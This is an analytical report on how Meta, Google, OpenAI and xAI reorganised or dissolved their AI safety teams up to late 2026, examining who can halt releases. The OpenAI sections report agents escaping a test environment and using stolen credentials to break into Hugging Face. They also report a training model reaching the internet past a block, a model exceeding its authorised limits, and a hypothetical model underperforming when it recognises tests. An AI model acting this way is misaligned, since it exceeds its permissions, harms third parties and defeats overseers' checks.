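Meta and Google have more often kept their safety staff and put them under different managers, whereas Microsoft eventually laid off what remained of its Ethics and Society team. Meta moved its Responsible AI team into product groups in 2023. Google moved some of its responsible AI staff into its main AI laboratory, DeepMind, in 2024. In September 2026 it moved about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

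### Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team

In November 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was dispersing its responsible AI team. Some members would join the generative AI product group, and others would work on AI infrastructure. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quotes a spokesperson saying Meta wanted to "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". Meta also said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

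This is the standard argument for embedding, and even ITPro, which thought Meta was disregarding safety, accepted that it made some sense. It is also unclear how much influence the team still had to lose. According to Business Insider, a restructuring earlier in 2023 had reduced it to a "shell of a team" with little autonomy and a lot of bureaucracy. But Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals in generative AI, so the group that took in some of these specialists was under heavy pressure to release products.

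Dispersal also makes the staff's later influence harder to trace, because no named team remains whose advice can be compared with what the company did. In August 2025, after Meta had dispersed its Responsible AI team, Reuters reported on a leaked document showing that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them. Former members of the Responsible AI team may have had nothing to do with the rules, but several departments approved rules that few people would defend in public, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

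### Risk reviews by questionnaire

Meta had other staff who checked new features for risks, such as those to privacy and young users. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. Previously, these staff had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People can still review a feature, but no longer do so by default.

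Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new or complicated cases, and that it audited the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be right if most decisions in a sensitive area are routine. But the system must then recognise the exceptions reliably, and like Microsoft's questionnaire, it relies on the product team's own answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy.

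Auditing a sample of the automated decisions would help less than it seems to. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 features a year, 20 of them seriously risky. The questionnaire sends 100 features to human experts, including 15 of the risky ones, and software approves the other 900. If auditors recheck 45 of those 900 at random, they have a better than three-in-four chance of finding none of the five risky features that got through, and could then report in good faith that the system was working well.

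In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the number of people it needed there, Business Insider reported. The company said the change reflected a mature programme and would help it work faster while keeping its compliance standards high.

In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. A delay is better evidence of commitment than a statement because the company gives something up. But it mainly shows that Zuckerberg can stop a launch. It would reveal more about Meta's structure if a safety specialist had found the problem and could have held the model back without his agreement.

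### Why dispersed staff lose arguments

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe in detail the obstacles responsible AI staff faced shortly before Meta's decision. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

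Product teams were usually friendly to these specialists until their advice threatened a launch date. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Sam, remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled schedules and often budgets, so a specialist who wanted a faulty dataset relabelled might have to persuade the product team to pay for it. Teams also tended to ask for advice after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. Embedding specialists in product teams makes early involvement more likely, which is the best argument for what Meta did, but product managers still set the deadlines.

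The specialists also struggled with metrics. Their companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and rarely had a comparable figure for harm avoided. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a product alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who wanted to help would ask what fairness score to aim for, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent, and the specialists often had no answer.

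Finally, reorganisations disrupted the relationships the specialists depended on. James had three bosses in three months. Like Microsoft's champions, most of these specialists had to rely on persuasion, so they needed to know which engineer would listen and whose support would sway a meeting. Some learned to avoid the words "ethics" and "fairness" and talk instead about making a better product. This knowledge takes months to build and is of little use in a different division, so a company can lose much of what made a safety team effective even if it keeps every member.

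These pressures made objecting risky. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch, without the seniority to stop the launch or any protection if he spoke up.

The study cannot show how common such experiences were. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The most frustrated people may have been the most eager to talk, or the most afraid to. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company, but six people is a tiny sample. The study did not compare dispersed teams with central ones or measure whether either made products safer.

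It also describes an earlier period, and its examples are mostly about fairness. The problem with metrics may be smaller for people who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since developers now publish safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. It probably remains for people who study how chatbots affect their users' mental health. Google's record since 2022 gives little reason to think that launch pressure or reorganisations have become less of a problem.

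### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with the company's algorithms. Google responded to the protests with a set of AI principles, and the team checked projects against them. The team drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, among others, according to *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Google's profile of the team's founder.

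The fullest account of the team is WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024). About 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. The team had some authority to stop projects, and it blocked the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. But most product teams could choose whether to ask for a review, whereas privacy reviews were mandatory for every project, so managers who expected the team to refuse could often avoid asking.

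In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance office of its global affairs division, saying this would make governance more centralised. Some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users. The team kept some influence after the move. Its work led Google to limit how its chatbot Bard, launched in 2023, used personal pronouns, so that people would be less likely to treat it as human. This was a fairly modest change that didn't require Google to delay or give up the product.

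In January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split the team. About 27 people moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and was also part of global affairs, and about three stayed where they were. Nobody appears to have lost their job. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the change would strengthen the work and put the team at the centre of an established operation that was already part of product reviews. But some of WIRED's sources said nobody had told them who would now review projects against the principles. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist and, like Gennai, one of its most influential people, left for the software company Salesforce the same month.

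In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then took over ethical reviews of the most advanced models, including Gemini, from Google's older review team. This change may have mattered more than the later split of the older team, but it attracted less attention because no team was broken up.

### Into DeepMind, and out again

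In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind. He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that these teams needed "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He presented the move as part of wider changes meant to help Google work faster.

Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council assessed projects against Google's AI principles and advised the teams working on them. A second council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future systems. DeepMind's safety staff could therefore turn to senior people in the same organisation as the developers, though Ibrahim was also responsible for running the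 laboratory.

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, took over running the laboratory. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said the Gemini models were "in good hands". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributed DeepMind's troubles to those three problems.

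About three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to global affairs. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move, and the newspaper had seen staff discussions on a message board. Other outlets largely repeated her story, so they add little independent confirmation.

Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

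Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini developers were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that they worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google may have wanted to keep the team at full strength, or it may have cared more about the new structure than about where its specialists thought they could do their work.

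Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products. Meta in 2023 and Pichai in 2024 had made similar promises about bringing staff closer. The table shows what each group moved towards and what it left.

| Move | Closer to | Further from |
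|---|---|---|
| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Product developers | One another |
| Google Research's responsible AI teams, 2024 | The people building models | Google's other researchers |
| DeepMind's responsibility team, 2026 | Google's other responsibility staff | The people building models |

Google's two explanations are hard to reconcile. If specialists needed to be near the model builders in 2024, it is not obvious why they no longer needed to be in 2026, when the models were more capable. Circumstances may have changed, for example if teams in different divisions were duplicating each other's tests, but Google did not say so in its short statement.

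### What the team keeps and what it may lose

*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that King gave the staff assurances about computing power, headcount and publication. These matter because large batches of tests need a lot of computing power, a team can become too small to carry out its plans, as Microsoft's ethics team did, and outsiders can check research only if the company lets staff publish it. But the assurances don't guarantee the team access to the Gemini developers' plans or give it authority to hold a release.

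An invented example shows why access matters even to a team with plenty of computing power. In March, developers decide to train a model on records of failed laboratory experiments so that it can help chemists find their mistakes. A tester who works nearby hears about this and writes new questions to check whether the model would help fix a failed attempt to make a toxin. In June, a tester in another division receives the finished model and runs last year's questions, which only ask for recipes. The model refuses all of them, and the tester reports that it is safe. This tester had as much computing power as the first but didn't know to ask about failed attempts. DeepMind's staff had a similar worry about choosing the right research questions.

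The effect on independence is less clear. The staff are more independent than before in one respect, because global affairs does not build Gemini and their new managers have less direct interest in a launch date than DeepMind's leaders do. But their new division argues Google's case to governments. If the testers found that Gemini gave real help with a biological weapon while colleagues were telling lawmakers that Google's safeguards were adequate, the testers' managers would have a reason to play the result down. The Responsible Innovation team had a similar worry in 2022.

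Besides lobbying, however, global affairs in 2024 contained the compliance office and trust and safety, which both have a duty to find problems. Reporting to the head of compliance would be quite different from reporting to the head of lobbying, even though both are in the same division.

The team could end up fairly independent but poorly informed, like NASA's headquarters safety office before the Columbia accident. By merging safety with research, OpenAI has taken on nearly the opposite risk.

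Some safety staff remain close to Google's model builders. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in DeepMind, and that the responsibility team kept its access to DeepMind's computing resources. Daily News is an anonymous aggregator and cites no source for which teams stayed, so that claim needs confirmation. If it is right, Google has separated many of the staff who test for dangerous abilities from those who work on how a model behaves. The testers gain some distance from colleagues whose safeguards they may have to criticise, but the two groups will need a reliable way to share findings.

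By early October 2026 the team had spent only about five weeks in its new division, too short a time to judge the move by its results. Gemini 4 was already in development when the team left DeepMind, so DeepMind's staff may have planned much of its testing under the old arrangement. Later models will provide a better test, particularly if Google publishes when the testers first got access, whether they saw early versions, and what the developers changed in response. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) states that its AI launches undergo expert reviews, which could mean review by an expert who had followed a model for six months or by one who had received it the week before.

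## OpenAI: safety teams formed, dissolved and merged into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also has a senior role in research. Two months later Google did the opposite, moving its testers away from the people who build its models. Before its July change, OpenAI had already closed three smaller teams that worked on the risks or the arrival of very capable AI, and it disputes a newspaper report that it closed a fourth at the end of that month. The merged structure faced a severe test within days, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company's servers.

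### Four teams

The table uses OpenAI's term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can.

| Team | Task | Size or resources | Head reported to | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much more capable than people | Promised 20% of computing power | Unclear, but the chief scientist was one of its two heads | Dissolved, with staff moved to other research groups |
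| AGI Readiness, to October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unclear | Unclear | Dissolved, with staff moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to February 2026 | Explain and promote OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Six or seven people | Chief executive | Dissolved, with staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Test models for catastrophic dangers and design safeguards | Unclear | Head of safety systems, in recent years | Disputed |

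Superalignment had the most ambitious task. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike gave themselves four years to work out how people could supervise a machine smarter than they are. The team published its first results in December 2023. It could not test how well people supervise a superhuman AI, so it used a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was much better than the weak model but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

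OpenAI made the team a large but vague promise of a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If the company had secured 100 units, the team would get five a year. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the end, the team's share would be only half a per cent, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

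Superalignment had a famous leader, Sutskever, and a public pledge of computing power, but it still had to ask other people for it. The case is weaker evidence about organisational structure than it might be, because Sutskever had lost his standing. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, he reportedly played a key part in the attempt to force out the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, before supporting his return.

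Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness and, before that, policy research, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When he left in October 2024, he said he wanted to publish more freely and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI then dispersed his team. It had just created another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam, who answered directly to Altman. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had nevertheless closed that team too and made Achiam chief futurist. The company described this as routine reorganisation. Neither team tested models before launch, so their closure is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's products became more dangerous.

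The Preparedness team matters most for launches. It assessed whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or speed up AI research. Having a dedicated team did not guarantee enough time for testing. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that the team had about a week to test GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

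### Safety under a vice-president of research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganisation to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would run safety systems under her on an interim basis.

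Heidecke joined in 2021 and took over safety systems in 2024, when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left. His job covered training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous abilities. According to the reports, he left after the reorganisation, but they do not show that he left because of it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research leader.

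Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

Suppose a full round of safety tests takes three weeks. A company that releases two models a year can wait until training ends before testing. If it releases one every month, it would be waiting for tests during most of the time between releases, so the testers have to start while researchers are still changing the model. The testers then need to know what is changing and why, which is easier to arrange when they and the researchers have the same boss.

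The drawback is that Glaese now answers for both research and safety. Before, two executives could take a dispute between a safety team and a research team to the top of the company. Now she can settle it herself, and her superiors may never learn of it. In the banks' terms, OpenAI has moved much of its second line of defence into the first. This is less worrying than it would be with a product manager in the job, because Glaese came from alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. But the next person to hold the post described in Chen's memo may have spent a career making models more capable.

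### Does OpenAI still have a Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the story for The Next Web on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the following day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson said OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

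Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether a team remains. Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, mentioned a head of preparedness who was still in post in July, but the August statement named only Jain and did not say whether anyone ranked between her and the subject leaders. If they still meet, share their results and write one assessment of each model, "disbanded" is too strong. If the team's name is now only a label for people in several departments, the denial is true only in a narrow sense.

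Suppose the cybersecurity testers find that a model deliberately does worse whenever it appears to recognise a test, just after the biology testers have recorded a reassuringly low score for the same model. In a single team, someone would point out in conversation that the low score may now mean nothing. With separate owners, Jain or one of her deputies has to see both results and connect them before launch. The invented company's embedded arrangement had the same weakness. A shared boss reduces the risk that nobody makes the connection but doesn't remove it, particularly if the boss also has a release every few weeks.

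### Who can stop a release or a training run

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its rules for releases, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Under the April 2025 version, staff report what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviews these reports and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still describes review by the advisory group and oversight by the board committee.

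Under the strict test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the Safety Advisory Group does not have stop authority because it only makes recommendations. Altman and the board committee do have it, and the committee is better protected than most such bodies. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of California that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's thresholds.

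OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, which showed that formal power is worth less if using it would break up the company. The dispute was about whether he had been candid with them, not about a particular launch. There is no public case of the Safety and Security Committee stopping a model that Altman wanted to release, so nobody outside knows what would happen if it tried.

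The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026 because its models are now reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

OpenAI's rules for training runs are newer and require a faster response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI announced in August. Software monitors a model's internal activity while it runs and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which reviews what the model did. If the software immediately detects a model in training searching for passwords, for example, OpenAI aims to alert staff within half an hour. If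 the alert suggests a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams have another half an hour to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

Under the rule, the run stops unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue, which puts the burden of proof where the Challenger commission wanted it. But three groups share the duty, so each could wait for the others to act. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since made stopping quicker by building a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the job's own software.

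The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI had, by coincidence, promised Superalignment the same percentage, but that team had to ask for its computing power, whereas the monitor uses it automatically whenever a covered model runs. This makes the monitor's resources much harder to withhold, which is an advantage of building safety into ordinary work, at least for safety measures that a company can automate.

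### The break-in at Hugging Face

The new rules were partly a response to a failure between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. The agents used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and looked there for information that would help with their task. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

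The break-in is not evidence against the merger, which was only days old, because OpenAI must have designed the test and its containment mostly under the old structure. A separate safety department might not have prevented the incident either. The danger came from a test of dangerous abilities, which is itself safety work, and the isolation around the test failed. Isolating such a test is a job for security engineers who know the research computers well. As with Microsoft's stolen key, the victim noticed before the company responsible did, which suggests that nobody at OpenAI, in any department, was watching closely enough.

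### Four stops in three months

OpenAI then stopped work several times, at some cost to itself.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Failures in everyday use that earlier tests had missed |
| August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The break-in, and signs that a new model, Astra, could be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
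| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got round a block on internet access |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small group of staff were using a model when it began to fail in ways the pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring. Staff discovered the problem because they were working with the model every day, as supporters of embedded safety work would predict.

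The August pause was much bigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company said that meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and many jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to safer systems. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that researchers could not proceed with their work until the requirements were met.

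Her statement shows an advantage of a merged structure. A head of safety outside research would have had to persuade the head of research to pause work, or appeal to someone more senior, while hundreds of researchers complained about idle projects. Glaese had authority over both safety and research. The drawback is that she can also use that authority to end a pause. Public accounts do not record who ordered each pause, or whether any safety specialist had asked for one earlier and failed to get it.

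The third stop also casts doubt on how the second one ended. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening these defences. Although some faults will survive any amount of checking, this one suggests that the company went back to work before it had tested the automatic stop.

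OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the new structure can hold back a product. The company's own tests found the fault before the model had hurt anyone outside, and it gave up a release planned for the following month. But circumstances made this decision unusually easy. OpenAI could still offer customers a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and after three months of embarrassing incidents another one would have been very damaging. It is still unknown whether the same people would stop a flagship model in a quiet year because of a result like Ana's 9 runs in 50.

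### The planned share sale

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, the company described the changes to Preparedness as "streamlining" before the sale. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently closed its video app, Sora, for similar reasons.

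There is only weak evidence that OpenAI pushed safety aside because of investors' money. Engadget reports staff cuts, but Constantin says that nobody appears to have lost a job, and a reorganisation without redundancies saves very little. OpenAI also had plenty of money. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, compared with over $40 billion in a report from mid-August. Both figures need caution because the jump is so steep, but a company anywhere in that range can afford a few dozen testers.

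Delaying a release costs far more than employing testers. If a new model would add 5 per cent to revenue of $70 billion, each month of waiting gives up nearly $300 million. Chen gave shorter release cycles as a reason for the merger in his memo, which makes it better evidence of commercial pressure than the timing of the share sale. The sale could encourage either faster releases or more caution. Buyers value growth, but they would also worry about a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was preparing the sale.

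### "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken"

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led safety transparency within the Safety Systems team. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. By the time he resigned, he considered the rules he had helped write inadequate.

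Robinson's complaint is mainly about culture. OpenAI releases systems, watches what goes wrong and improves the safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as models become more capable. In the passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they appear. He wants AI companies to borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build in enough layers of protection to keep one mistake from causing a disaster. One of his examples is the alert on 20 September that failed to shut down the model.

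Robinson also gives a reason related to staffing. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, citing Business Insider, reports him saying that he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had hardly any time for it. Changing whom safety specialists report to does not solve this problem. If they are all busy testing launches, nobody redesigns how the company tests, and moving them closer to the researchers may make the problem worse by giving them more to do.

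The essay is one person's account, and Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. He may still be right, but others on his team may have seen things differently. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and detecting misbehaviour earlier in training, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The summer's pauses showed that the reply was accurate, but it does not address Robinson's main point, because nearly all of them began after something had already gone wrong.

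### Three dismissals

On 1 October, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, who was on the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's investigation, which reportedly began after a September article about a design in Astra that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats.

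The three researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when METR's team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says his managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

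The three researchers published a letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, warning that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They did not say what information was involved.

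Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs and would be entitled to dismiss people who leaked them. In April 2024, it had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers.

But whoever is right, other safety researchers who need advice from outside specialists now have to guess which conversations could end their careers, and the cautious choice is to say nothing. At Boeing, this kind of fear outlasted the reorganisation. OpenAI could have an outside firm survey its safety staff anonymously to find out whether it has the same problem, and publish the result. Clearer rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would also help, particularly now that evaluators are working inside the company.

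### The outside assessors

On 16 November, two months after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of evaluations. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

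The terms on publishing have improved. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included contract terms that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Apollo says that OpenAI can now ask it to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

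The assessors have much less access than employees do. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, who need OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. According to MINT Research, Brundage's new organisation, AVERI, argues that credible audits depend on deep access to non-public information. This first round offers only partial access of this kind.

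The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this would mean asking, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group ever recommended against a launch and what Altman did next. However, OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

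## xAI: making safety everyone's job

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, and the AI business is now also called SpaceXAI. A reorganisation that month left xAI with no safety team on its organisation chart, whereas OpenAI kept its safety staff when it moved them into research. Musk told critics that safety was everyone's job, and he cited SpaceX and his carmaker, Tesla.

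### Musk's argument

On 11 February Musk wrote that xAI had reorganised "to improve speed of execution" and had parted with some people, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*. Two days later The Verge published interviews with two unnamed former employees in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that safety was "a dead org at xAI" and that the company had let its safety team go. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" because Musk equated safety with censorship.

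When a blogger posted some of these quotations on X, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, not that of "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger's own account, reproduces the reply. Musk added that Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, both without a safety team, and that NASA trusted SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other to fly astronauts.

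Musk's argument is stronger than many of his critics acknowledged. NASA's safety department did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the Navy's reactor programme managed without a separate one. But the Navy also gave technical authority to people who had no delivery date to meet, and Musk mentions nothing comparable at xAI in his reply.

Musk objects to safety departments, but he does consider AI dangerous. He has called it an existential threat since 2014, and *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that the danger was "very significant at this point".

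The two former employees are weak sources on the new arrangement, though more useful on what came before it. One left before the reorganisation and the other earlier in the year, so neither could say much about how xAI worked afterwards. Several outlets repeated their remarks without adding other sources.

### The team xAI had

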